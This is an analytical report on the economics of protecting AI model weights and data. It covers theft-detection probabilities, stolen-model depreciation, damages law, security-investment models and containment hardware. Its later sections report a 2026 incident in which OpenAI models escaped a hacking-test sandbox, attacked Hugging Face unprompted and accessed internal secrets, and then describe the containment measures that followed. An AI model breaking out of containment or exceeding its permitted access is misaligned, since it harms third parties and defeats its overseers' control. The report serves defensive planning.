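Let q be the probability that someone has stolen a developer's model weights, judged before looking at the public record. Let D be the probability that such a theft would have become publicly known by now. If nobody has reported one, the probability of a theft is

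q(1 − D) / (1 − qD)

The top of the fraction is the chance of a theft that stayed secret. The bottom is the chance of hearing nothing, whether or not there was a theft. The formula gives these results:

| Estimate before looking (q) | After silence, if D = 0.2 | After silence, if D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 13% |

If most thefts would come to light, silence is reassuring. If few would, the answer is little more than the original guess.

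No leading developer has confirmed a theft of its closed weights, but D is probably low for such thefts. The public learns of a theft only if someone notices it and then discloses it. If a developer would notice half of all thefts, and 40% of those would become public, D is 0.2. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so they give a developer little reason to disclose a theft of weights. Recent thefts have also had less time to become public. The developer's own security staff are slightly better placed, because their D depends only on noticing the theft.

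D also depends on the thief. Extortion gangs such as Lapsus$ make their thefts known, while intelligence services prefer to keep theirs secret. Suppose the 30% consists of a 15% chance of theft by criminals, with D at 0.9, and a 15% chance of theft by a government, with D at 0.1, and assume that at most one of them stole anything. If no theft is reported, the total falls to about 18%, of which the government accounts for 16 points. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against extortion but very poor evidence against espionage.

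An undetected theft is more likely across the industry than at any one developer. Suppose five developers each have a 30% prior chance of having had their weights stolen, the thefts are independent, and D, the chance of detecting a theft, is 0.2. If none of them has detected a theft, there is still a 77% chance that at least one has lost its weights. With D at 0.9, that chance is 19%.

Bengio and colleagues call a wider version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, and conclusive data on weight theft may never arrive.

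### Losses that grow and losses that fade

The cost of an undetected loss depends on what happens while nobody knows about it. If the X-ray company's server logs 8,000 new scans a day and a stranger can read the logs, the stranger has had access to 240,000 scans after 30 days and 2.4 million after 300. If a poisoned model misses disease in one extra scan in 10,000, it fails about 24 patients in the first 30 days and 240 after 300. Repairs also cost more with every monthly update that the company has to repeat.

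When an intruder copies a model's weights, most of the harm comes at once. Detecting the theft later still has some value, because an intruder who still has access can copy later versions too.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models lose market share, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. The sample was 62 model versions that were among the most capable on sale when they were released. The typical version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue 12 weeks after its launch period, and about 96% after a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

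At that rate, stealing a model slowly brings the thief little benefit. Brown and colleagues estimate that extracting compressed weights through a chatbot's text would take 187.5 days. Even if the thief started right after the launch period, the model would have only about 15% of its original share left by the time the theft finished.

But revenue fell much less than share, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. A version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than before. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the fall would have been 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue. A year-old stolen copy might therefore still earn its thief a good deal, depending on how fast demand grows.

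The speed of the decline also depends on what the model is used for. A leading version's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of text, but the researchers expect large companies with tested systems to switch more slowly. A hospital that has approved one X-ray model is probably slower still, so that model's weights may stay valuable to the company that made it for years.

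Know-how seems to hold its value longer than weights. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses about 96% of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses only 39% to 50%. This suggests that stolen knowledge of how a leading model was made would stay useful long after the model itself had become ordinary. The estimate is indirect, though, and no developer discloses how its spending divides between individual versions and lasting capability.

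### What a stolen model is worth

*Intellectual Property Valuation Basics for Technology Transfer Professionals* (2025), a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, covers a cost method, a market approach and an income approach. The cost method values an asset by what it would cost to recreate. The market approach uses the price of something similar. The income approach adds up the asset's expected future earnings, counting later earnings for less than earlier ones. Developers of leading closed models rarely sell their weights outright, so there are few prices for the market approach to use.

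The cost method is the easiest to apply. In the retraining example, the X-ray company spent $600,000 on computing, and rechecking all its labels would have cost $2.4 million. If making the labels costs the same as checking them, a rival would need about $3 million to build an equal model. That figure measures what the thief saved, not what the company lost, because the company still has its model.

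That saving also shrinks over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve. At that rate, RAND's figure of $78 million for GPT-4 would fall to about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. A thief who stole the model when it was two years old would save about $5 million in training costs.

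Papers disagree about how much a thief saves beyond that. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a server's memory, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the owner's advantage. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that the thief still has to pay to run the model. If models come to use far more computing for each answer, running costs could far exceed the training cost that the thief avoided. The second argument seems stronger for a thief who wants to serve millions of customers. It is less reassuring when the thief needs only a few thousand answers, as a criminal group looking for software flaws might.

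The income approach estimates the owner's loss more closely, since that loss is mainly the loss of its lead over competitors. Suppose each of the X-ray company's 40 hospitals brings in $50,000 of profit a year. A rival that would have needed two years to catch up gets the weights, enters the market at once and takes ten hospitals. The company loses 10 × $50,000 × 2, or $1 million. If an intelligence service copies the weights and never sells anything, the company loses no sales, although recreating the model would still cost $3 million. The two-year figure is the weak point, since nobody can observe when the rival would have caught up without the theft.

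The advantage a thief gains from stolen know-how can be short-lived but worth a lot of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret technique that halves the cost of a $100 million training run saves a thief $50 million on each run, but only until the thief's own researchers would have found something as good.

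### What courts have awarded

US courts disagree about how to value stolen trade secrets. In one case, Epic Systems, a hospital software company, sued Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company. According to MoloLamken's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026), Epic presented evidence of what it would have cost to develop the secrets. An expert for TCS replied that the figure should be 30% to 40% lower because labour is cheaper in India. The court awarded Epic $140 million, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld that part of the damages as the value of TCS's head start.

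The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a narrower view in a dispute between two other software companies, Syntel and TriZetto. A jury had awarded TriZetto $285 million for the development costs Syntel avoided. Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Rules on Trade Secret Specificity and Unjust Enrichment* (2023) explains that in May 2023 the judges agreed that Syntel had misused the secrets but threw out the award. According to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, a second trial on damages ended with $70 million for lost profits, about a quarter of what the first jury had awarded for the same theft based on avoided costs.

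A later Seventh Circuit case, between the radio makers Motorola and Hytera, narrowed the gap between the circuits, but Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd* reports that they still differ over whether the owner must have suffered a matching harm before it can recover the thief's savings. That question matters a great deal for model weights, because copying them can save the thief a fortune without reducing the owner's sales.

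Court awards are a poor guide to the cost of undetected theft because the owner of secretly copied weights has no one to sue and no evidence that the weights were used. ArentFox Schiff's *Seventh Circuit Affirms the Availability of Head Start Damages* notes that Epic won partly because it could show that TCS had used specific secrets.

### Choosing how much to spend

A company has to set its security budget without waiting for better figures. The standard starting point is a model from two economists at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It considers one set of information. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. Spending z reduces that probability to S(z).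 The company should choose the z that minimises

S(z) × L + z

which is its remaining expected loss plus what it spends. The best point comes where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

To get numbers out, the model needs a formula for S(z). One of the simplest that Gordon and Loeb consider is

S(z) = v / (1 + αz)

where α measures how much security a dollar buys. The best spending is then (√(vαL) − 1) / α, or zero if that is negative.

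The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attack is certain, a successful one costs $100 million, v is 0.2 and α is one per $1 million. The first $1 million of spending then halves the chance of a breach, and $3 million cuts it to a quarter of its original level. With no spending, the expected loss is $20 million. The best amount to spend is $(√20 − 1) million, or $3.47 million. This lowers the chance of a breach to about 4.5% and the total expected cost, including the spending, to $7.94 million.

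*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, applies the same curve to one of its hypothetical databases, also worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach. It arrives at an investment of $4 million because it considers spending only in whole millions. The fourth million reduces the expected loss by exactly $1 million, so the company breaks even on it.

Now suppose the company estimates v from its own history but notices only some of its breaches. If it notices one in four, it concludes that v is 0.05 and spends accordingly, while the true v is still 0.2:

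| Share of breaches noticed | v the company believes | What it spends | True total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | $3.47 million | $7.94 million |
| One in two | 0.10 | $2.16 million | $8.49 million |
| One in four | 0.05 | $1.24 million | $10.18 million |
| One in twenty | 0.01 | Nothing | $20 million |

The company that notices one breach in four spends about a third of the right amount on security, and its next dollar would save four dollars. It cannot tell this from its own records, because its budget looks ideal when only the detected breaches are counted. If it improved its logs, it would find more breaches and look less secure.

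The table assumes that an unnoticed breach costs the company as much as a noticed one, which is often wrong. Much of the cost in breach surveys goes on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, and a company pays for none of these if it never finds out about the breach. If the three in four breaches that go unnoticed cost $40 million each instead of $100 million, the average loss falls to $55 million and the best amount to spend falls to $2.32 million, which is still nearly twice what the company spends.

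### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of formulas they examined, the best amount to spend on security is never more than about 37% of vL, the expected loss with no added security. For the formula in the example, the limit is 25%, and the best amount in the example itself is 17%.

The 37% is 1/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The derivation is easiest when each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−az). The best spending, as a share of vL, is then ln(y)/y, where y = avL. This share is largest when y = e, where it equals 1/e.

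The limit makes intuitive sense because the first measures a company takes, such as turning on a login, remove a lot of risk cheaply, and later ones remove less. The company should therefore stop well before it has spent as much as it stands to lose.

In the second family of formulas, protection becomes extremely expensive when vulnerability is very high. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending on protection is worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, the company would do better to protect something else. Know-how that hundreds of engineers discuss every day may be too vulnerable to be worth protecting, while a weights file that few people need to read probably is not.

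Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every reasonable formula. Willemson showed that it isn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, which gives formulas that meet all of the original conditions but call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about how smoothly the curve bends, that share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though these departed further from the original model.

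In Willemson's examples, enough money can remove practically all of the risk. Suppose the expected loss is $20 million and complete protection also costs $20 million. If the risk falls steeply at first and then levels off as spending rises, the best spending can be about $10 million, which brings the total cost, including the remaining expected loss, down to $15 million. If the risk falls in nearly a straight line, each dollar buys almost the same protection as the last, so the best spending is nearly $20 million. The company barely breaks even in that case, so the counterexamples near 100% of the expected loss are not a strong argument for huge budgets.

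Fixed costs are a more practical exception to the rule, which assumes that the company already has some security, such as access controls and someone responsible for them, and is deciding how much to add. A company starting from nothing has to pay for these basics first. If they cost $5 million in the example, total spending rises to $8.47 million, or 42% of the expected loss. The spending would still be worthwhile, because the total expected cost of $12.94 million is well below the $20 million expected loss.

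Mathematicians have since extended the 37% rule to a much broader range of formulas, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. Willemson's other objection is harder to answer. He sees no reason to assume that any of the original formulas describes how risk falls in a real system. Even if a company calculates its best spending to the nearest dollar, the result may rest on guesses about the shape of the curve and the values of α, v and L.

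The model also assumes a fixed probability of attack, but a government that wants a particular set of weights will try another route if the first one fails. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses, because a company that would be ruined by losing $1 billion should not treat a 1% chance of that loss as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

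Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method that the security executive Jack Jones developed in the 2000s. Analysts account for uncertainty by estimating ranges. They break a risk into how often a loss occurs and how much each loss costs. The frequency depends on how often someone attacks and how often an attack succeeds. The cost includes direct costs, such as repairs, and costs that arise when customers, regulators or courts react.

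For each part, the analysts estimate a low, a likely and a high value. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range, calculates the loss for one simulated year and repeats this many thousands of times. WIPO includes the same technique among its methods for valuing intellectual property.

Suppose the X-ray company's analysts think there is a 10% chance of a serious breach each year. They are 90% sure a breach would cost between $1 million and $100 million, with $10 million as the middle value. In 100,000 simulated years, about 90,000 have no loss. About 10,000 have a breach, and in about 500 of those the loss exceeds $100 million. A manager can use these results to see the chance of a loss the company could not survive, which a single average would not show.

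If the losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary a hundredfold, the average breach costs about $27 million, and the worst 5% of breaches account for about 40% of total losses.

The result therefore depends heavily on the part of the range that the analysts know least about. If they keep the middle value at $10 million but raise the upper end from $100 million to $300 million, and lower the bottom end in proportion, the estimated average cost of a breach triples to about $85 million. That increase comes from one doubtful judgement about the worst cases. Simulating more years would only calculate the effect of that judgement more precisely.

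Past incidents are little help in estimating how often such rare events occur. Suppose five leading developers had each gone four years without a known theft of weights, for a total of 20 company-years. Even if each had a 14% chance of a theft every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in that time. This assumes that every theft becomes known. If only one in five does, the chance of seeing none would be the same with an annual theft risk of 70%.

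The usual data sources are weakest for extreme losses. IBM's survey leaves out very large breaches, and nobody has put a price on the theft of a leading model by a hostile government. A FAIR analysis of such a theft should give a very wide range, and the most useful thing it could show is which guess matters most. If the company would make the same decision anywhere in that range, it doesn't need a better estimate.

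### Harm to people outside the company

FAIR counts outsiders' reactions only when they cost the company money. A patient whose scans leak is counted only if they sue, and patients have no reason to sue over a breach that nobody has noticed.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that adds the two kinds of loss together. L_P is the private loss to the company, L_E is the loss to everyone else, and the best spending for society depends on their sum. To continue the invented example, suppose a breach costs the company $100 million and patients and hospitals another $200 million:

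| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $3.47 million | $6.75 million |
| Company's expected cost, including spending | $7.94 million | $9.33 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $8.94 million | $5.16 million |
| Total | $16.89 million | $14.49 million |

The extra spending would cost the company $1.39 million and save outsiders $3.78 million, so a company that considers only its own finances has no reason to do it.

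Bankruptcy widens the gap. If a loss of $50 million would ruin the X-ray company, it can't lose more than that itself, however large the damage. With the lognormal losses from the FAIR example, its own average loss per breach falls from $27 million to about $17 million, and creditors, customers and patients bear the rest.

The outsiders can include other AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had broken into another AI company on its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. A developer deciding how much to spend on containing its models would not normally have counted a competitor's clean-up costs.

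Some of an owner's losses are not losses to society. If a rival uses stolen weights to sell a cheaper service, some of the owner's lost profit goes to the rival and its customers. The wider harm comes from developers having less reason to invest in new models and from people using stolen copies without their safeguards to attack others, and neither can be priced reliably.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause outsiders would help, but less so if most breaches stay hidden. Suppose the company in the example had to compensate outsiders in full, but only for the one breach in four that came to light. On average it would pay $50 million per breach instead of $200 million and spend $4.48 million on security, still well short of $6.75 million. A court could make up the difference by charging four times the harm for each breach that came to light, but many companies could not pay $800 million.

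Public money avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Joint investment by governments and AI developers ranked sixth among its top priorities, partly because some protections against hostile governments cost more than a single company can justify commercially. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from such partnerships.

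## Building security in first compared with adding it later

NCSC and CISA say that early security prevents costly redesigns, but the cost of adding a protection late varies greatly from one protection to another. The evidence is old and patchy for the common claim that a mistake costs 100 times as much to fix after release as at the design stage. If that were generally true, the X-ray company should build every protection it might ever need before it trains its first model.

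### Where the 100-fold figure comes from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the best-known comparison of the cost of fixing errors found at different stages of a project in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He used figures from large projects of the 1970s at companies including IBM, TRW and GTE. On large projects, a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software should do) could cost about 100 times as much to fix once the software was in use as at the requirements stage. The ratio was much lower on small projects.

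Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the 100-fold figure in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), but put the ratio at about five to one for small, non-critical systems. They also said that good architecture could greatly reduce the ratio, even on large projects, by confining each change to a small part of the program. People who quote the 100-fold figure usually leave out both points.

Another version of the claim has a weaker source. Many presentations credit the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" with finding that an error costing 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Roger Pressman's 1987 textbook *Software Engineering* made these numbers popular. When the software consultant Laurent Bossavit looked for the study behind them, he could trace them only to course notes from an internal IBM training programme, and found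 no data.

Even with good data, such ratios can mislead, because the errors that engineers find late differ from the ones they find early. Suppose a team finds 90 easy errors early and fixes each in an hour, then finds ten hard ones after release and spends 20 hours on each. Each late fix takes 20 times as long as an early one, even if the hard errors would have taken 20 hours each at any stage.

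### What 171 projects showed

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the claim that errors take more effort to fix later, using records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. The engineers had logged the stage at which each error entered the work, the stage at which they removed it and the time they spent on it. The effort to fix errors in a later stage was "not consistently or substantially greater" than the effort to fix them soon after they appeared. The researchers believed this was the largest study of the effect at the time. They suggested that the effect might be limited to older tools and methods, or to some kinds of project.

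All the projects followed the Team Software Process, which is disciplined and includes frequent reviews, so less careful teams might get worse results. The study is still much better evidence than a set of course notes, and it rules out a 100-fold increase as a general rule for software errors.

It is less informative about security architecture, because fixing a logged error is a different job from redesigning a system. If the X-ray model's software rounds a measurement the wrong way, an engineer can correct one line in the first month or the thirtieth. But suppose the company keeps all its scans in one shared folder that every program can read. Three programs use the folder in the first month, and 60 use it three years later. If each program takes two days to adapt, separating the hospitals' scans would take six days in the first month and 120 days three years later. The work grows 20-fold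 because more programs rely on the folder, not because the mistake is older.

Boehm and Basili's point about architecture applies here too. If the company had made every program fetch its scans through one small piece of software, the engineers could add the separation there at any time without changing the other programs.

Hardware can make late changes much more expensive. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues at NASA estimated costs for systems such as spacecraft and military aircraft. A requirements mistake that cost 1 unit to fix immediately would cost 21 to 78 units during final assembly and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system was operating. The last range is too wide for planning, and part of the work rests on a hypothetical project. An AI data centre probably falls between these systems and ordinary software,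 since its owner can change the programs every day but can't easily change the chips or the building.

### Which protections a company can add later

| Protection | Adding it to a system already in use | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A software update, plus changes to every program that connects | Earlier visits by strangers |
| Encryption of stored files | Converting the files and managing the keys | Readable copies that someone has already made |
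| Egress limit | A network setting, once the owner knows how much traffic customers need | Data that has already left |
| Access log or provenance record | A change of settings or working habits | The missing history |
| Isolated training network | Moving each job and replacing the services it used | Anything an intruder learned before the move |
| Protection inside the processors | New servers, if the old ones lack the feature | Weights copied from the old servers |
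| Building security | Construction work, or a move to another site | Visits and thefts before the work |

The measures in the upper rows are mostly software, and a company can often add them in days or weeks. Other people's habits can slow this down, as with Ray, whose developer took nearly two years to add a login.

None of these measures can recover a secret once someone has copied it. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can't take back a copy of its model's weights, and a patient can't change the illness that a leaked scan shows.

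Encryption has a similar problem as its methods age. Faisal reported that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If a thief copied the X-ray company's encrypted backups last year, switching to a stronger method this year won't protect those copies.

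### Measures that take years

RAND's 2024 report on model weights listed several measures that developers could take quickly, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them. For protection against the most capable governments, RAND urged developers to start early on three others that could take years: physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware to hold the weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

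A physical limit on egress bandwidth is stronger than the usual software limit, which an intruder with enough control of the network could raise. If the only cable out of the room can carry no more than 10 megabits a second, the intruder can't send more than 108 gigabytes a day, whatever the settings. The owner has to plan the building and the service around that cable, which is difficult once customers depend on a faster one.

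Some measures on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' know-how scale would also take years. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank AI security priorities by importance, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for model weights came eighth. Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected area of the processor that the machine's other software can't read. Neither measure was among the six they rated most cost-effective, which were cheaper projects such as a library of security guidance, standards for testing defences, and incident response plans.

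Replacing hardware early is expensive. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of servers that should last five years, and after two years decides that it needs a security feature they lack. If it replaces them immediately, it loses their remaining $600 million of value, less whatever it can sell them for. If it waits for them to wear out, it goes three more years without the protection.

### Shuffling the weights in memory

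*CloakLM* is an attempt to add protection without new hardware. It is meant for developers who rent servers in someone else's data centre. The developer controls the software on those servers, but other people may be able to reach the surrounding equipment and copy the raw contents of a graphics processor's memory. Such a copy is easy to use because ordinary serving software stores the model's weights in long, orderly blocks.

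CloakLM breaks up that order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering their contents over separate two-megabyte pages of memory. The server keeps a map of where each page is, so the model runs as before, but someone with only the raw copy has to work out how the pages fit together. CloakLM also sends filler traffic over the link between the processor and the rest of the machine, which slows down anyone copying through that link.

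CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM, two free programs that many developers already use. The researchers tested it on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights. In the smallest model, the share of the memory stored in neighbouring pages fell from 91% to 2%. In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a copied model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it.

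The number of possible page orders explains the second result. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders. The researchers' attack tried orders one after another, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer, so it had no realistic chance of finishing. A thief might not need to try every order, because statistical patterns could show which pages belong together. A thief who already has the copy could also work on it for months instead of eight hours. The researchers say they aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy.

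They measured no slowdown in the individual steps of producing an answer. Reshuffling the pages takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, and they suggest doing it once every 1,000 steps. If each step takes 30 milliseconds and the model must stop for a 1.6-second reshuffle, running time would rise by about 5%. An owner could reduce this delay by reshuffling less often, but a thief would then have longer to study each arrangement.

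CloakLM has two larger limits. It assumes that nobody has broken into the server, so it would not stop the thief in Brown and colleagues' formula, who reads the weights from inside. The researchers also lacked the equipment for one of the two attacks they studied, so they simulated it in software. In that attack, a device monitors traffic inside the machine.

### Secure hardware for weights

Confidential computing covers some of what CloakLM leaves out, and recent Nvidia processors already support it. The technique shuts out the data centre's own management software and encrypts data on its way between processors. CloakLM puts the added delay at 10% to 20% per answer. It also notes that the weights remain unencrypted in the processor's memory, where someone with physical access might still read them, and that a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group.

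A dedicated module for model weights would go further. RAND compared the idea to the hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys, which use a key on request but never reveal it. A module for weights would likewise accept questions and return answers without releasing the model.

Building such a module for a large model is much harder. A cryptographic key is a few dozen or a few hundred bytes long, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and the processors have to read them repeatedly to generate an answer. According to the CloakLM paper, encrypting the memory that holds them would slow every access too much to be practical. The processors would therefore probably have to sit inside the tamper-resistant casing, along with their power supply and cooling. Gekker and colleagues still describe the module as something to "design and build", so nobody can yet compare its overhead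 with CloakLM's.

A developer that wants protection this year can try CloakLM on its existing servers, or turn on confidential computing if its processors support it. If the developer expects a hostile government to gain physical access to its machines in five years, neither will be enough, and work on the module has to begin well before then.

### OpenAI's redesign of 2026

OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure while using it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). During a test of their hacking skills, the models had escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

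*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. About two months before Hugging Face's announcement, an internal OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, 19 days before the announcement, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

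OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first round of repairs. The company stopped research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and checked each one before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused one kind of training on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It separated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and one another, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A month after the breach, many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

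*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access in a separate incident, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

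OpenAI then chose a simpler and more drastic design. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. The November document extends the changes to three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around the training systems. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

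For other alarms, staff can use a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of their decision. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects to every research job that runs a model, and the models' output also stops if the system fails. That default is hard to add to jobs that different teams have already set up differently, because each job must first depend on the central system.

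OpenAI also wants written evidence of safety before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the September pause, proposes structured arguments about risk like those in the aviation and nuclear industries, though the company calls this an aspiration for now.

### How much of OpenAI's cost came from being late

Starting earlier would not have reduced some of these costs for OpenAI. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and an earlier start would have meant paying for that computing for longer.

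The two pauses, the one-by-one checks and the move to new environments resulted mostly from adding security late. The pauses totalled about 25 days, though they covered different work. That is a long time in this market. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model typically loses half its share within 12 weeks of its launch period. Hugging Face had to pay for its own clean-up, and OpenAI also faces an investigation by Alabama's attorney general.

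Part of the loss had little to do with design. If the staff on duty had stopped the test on 27 June, OpenAI might have avoided the breach using the tools it already had.

OpenAI also might not have built the right safeguards if it had begun a year earlier. Before the breach, it concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on models its own staff were using, because it considered those the most dangerous, but the models broke out during a test. Even the August design, which OpenAI drew up with full knowledge of the first breach, failed about a month later.

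In 2024, RAND recommended training models on isolated networks, mainly to keep thieves out. A barrier between the training machines and the internet also makes it harder for a model to get out. OpenAI announced such a barrier 14 weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. A rich company can therefore make even a large change to its network in months, but it may have to interrupt its main work to do so.

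### The case for waiting

Security slows research. Brianna Rosen, the former White House security official, says OpenAI and Anthropic need to cut more systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers who can't download a library or look at a colleague's results will get less done every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

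A company may also spend the money on protection against a threat that never arrives. A start-up that spends its first million dollars on protection from foreign spies may fail before any of them target it. *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) argues more generally that when a company doesn't know which attacks it will face, it can be rational to hold back part of the security budget until a breach shows where the money would do the most good.

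Security designs also go out of date quickly. A developer that built its defences around the AI systems of 2024 would have had little reason to expect one of its own models to break into another company. Chips and serving software change every few years too, so a protection that depends on them may need replacing before it has stopped an attack.

### When each side is right

An invented example shows how these arguments combine. Suppose the X-ray company could give each hospital's scans their own encrypted storage for $100,000 if it did so at the design stage. There is a 20% chance that hospitals will demand this in two years. If the company waits, there is a chance p that it will first suffer a $2 million breach that separate storage would have prevented. Adding the storage later costs k times as much. Building it first is cheaper if

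$100,000 < 0.2 × k × $100,000 + p × $2 million

| Cost of adding it later, compared with building it first (k) | Expected cost of adding it later | Building first is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $20,000 | 4% |
| 4 times as much | $80,000 | 1% |
| 100 times as much | $2 million | 0% |

If the 100-fold rule were true, the company should build the storage now even if it were certain that no breach would happen before a later build. If a late change costs the same as an early one, as Menzies and colleagues' results suggest for ordinary errors, waiting is reasonable when the risk of a breach during the wait is below 4%. Running costs are another reason to wait. If the separate storage cost $30,000 a year to run, the thresholds in the first two rows would rise to 7% and 4%.

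Waiting therefore makes most sense for software that a company can add in one place, that is expensive to run, and that protects something replaceable. The company also has to be able to detect attacks, because under Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's strategy it learns from breaches where to spend its money. A company that misses most of its breaches will also underestimate p and so wait too long.

The case for building security in first is strongest for model weights, patient data and anything else that nobody can take back once it has been copied. It is also strong for measures that take a long time to develop. If a secure weight module takes five years to develop and a developer starts only when it sees a serious threat, the developer will be exposed for those five years. When many programs will rely on a choice, as with the shared folder, it is cheaper to make that choice carefully at the start.

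A company can build in some protections at the start and add others later. The X-ray company could route all access to its scans through one program, keep logs from the first day, and buy servers that support confidential computing, even if it leaves that feature off for now. These steps cost relatively little and make the expensive measures easier to add later. They also let the company change its encryption method in one place when the old one becomes outdated.

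Anne Neuberger's view that the leading developers "could do a lot more" is easiest to defend for measures of this kind and for the quick ones on RAND's list. It doesn't settle how much they should spend on SL5, which would sacrifice much more research. She also says the government should require more of them, which would address one of the better reasons for delay. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, but a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage, at least within the countries that adopt it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, similarly says that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control.
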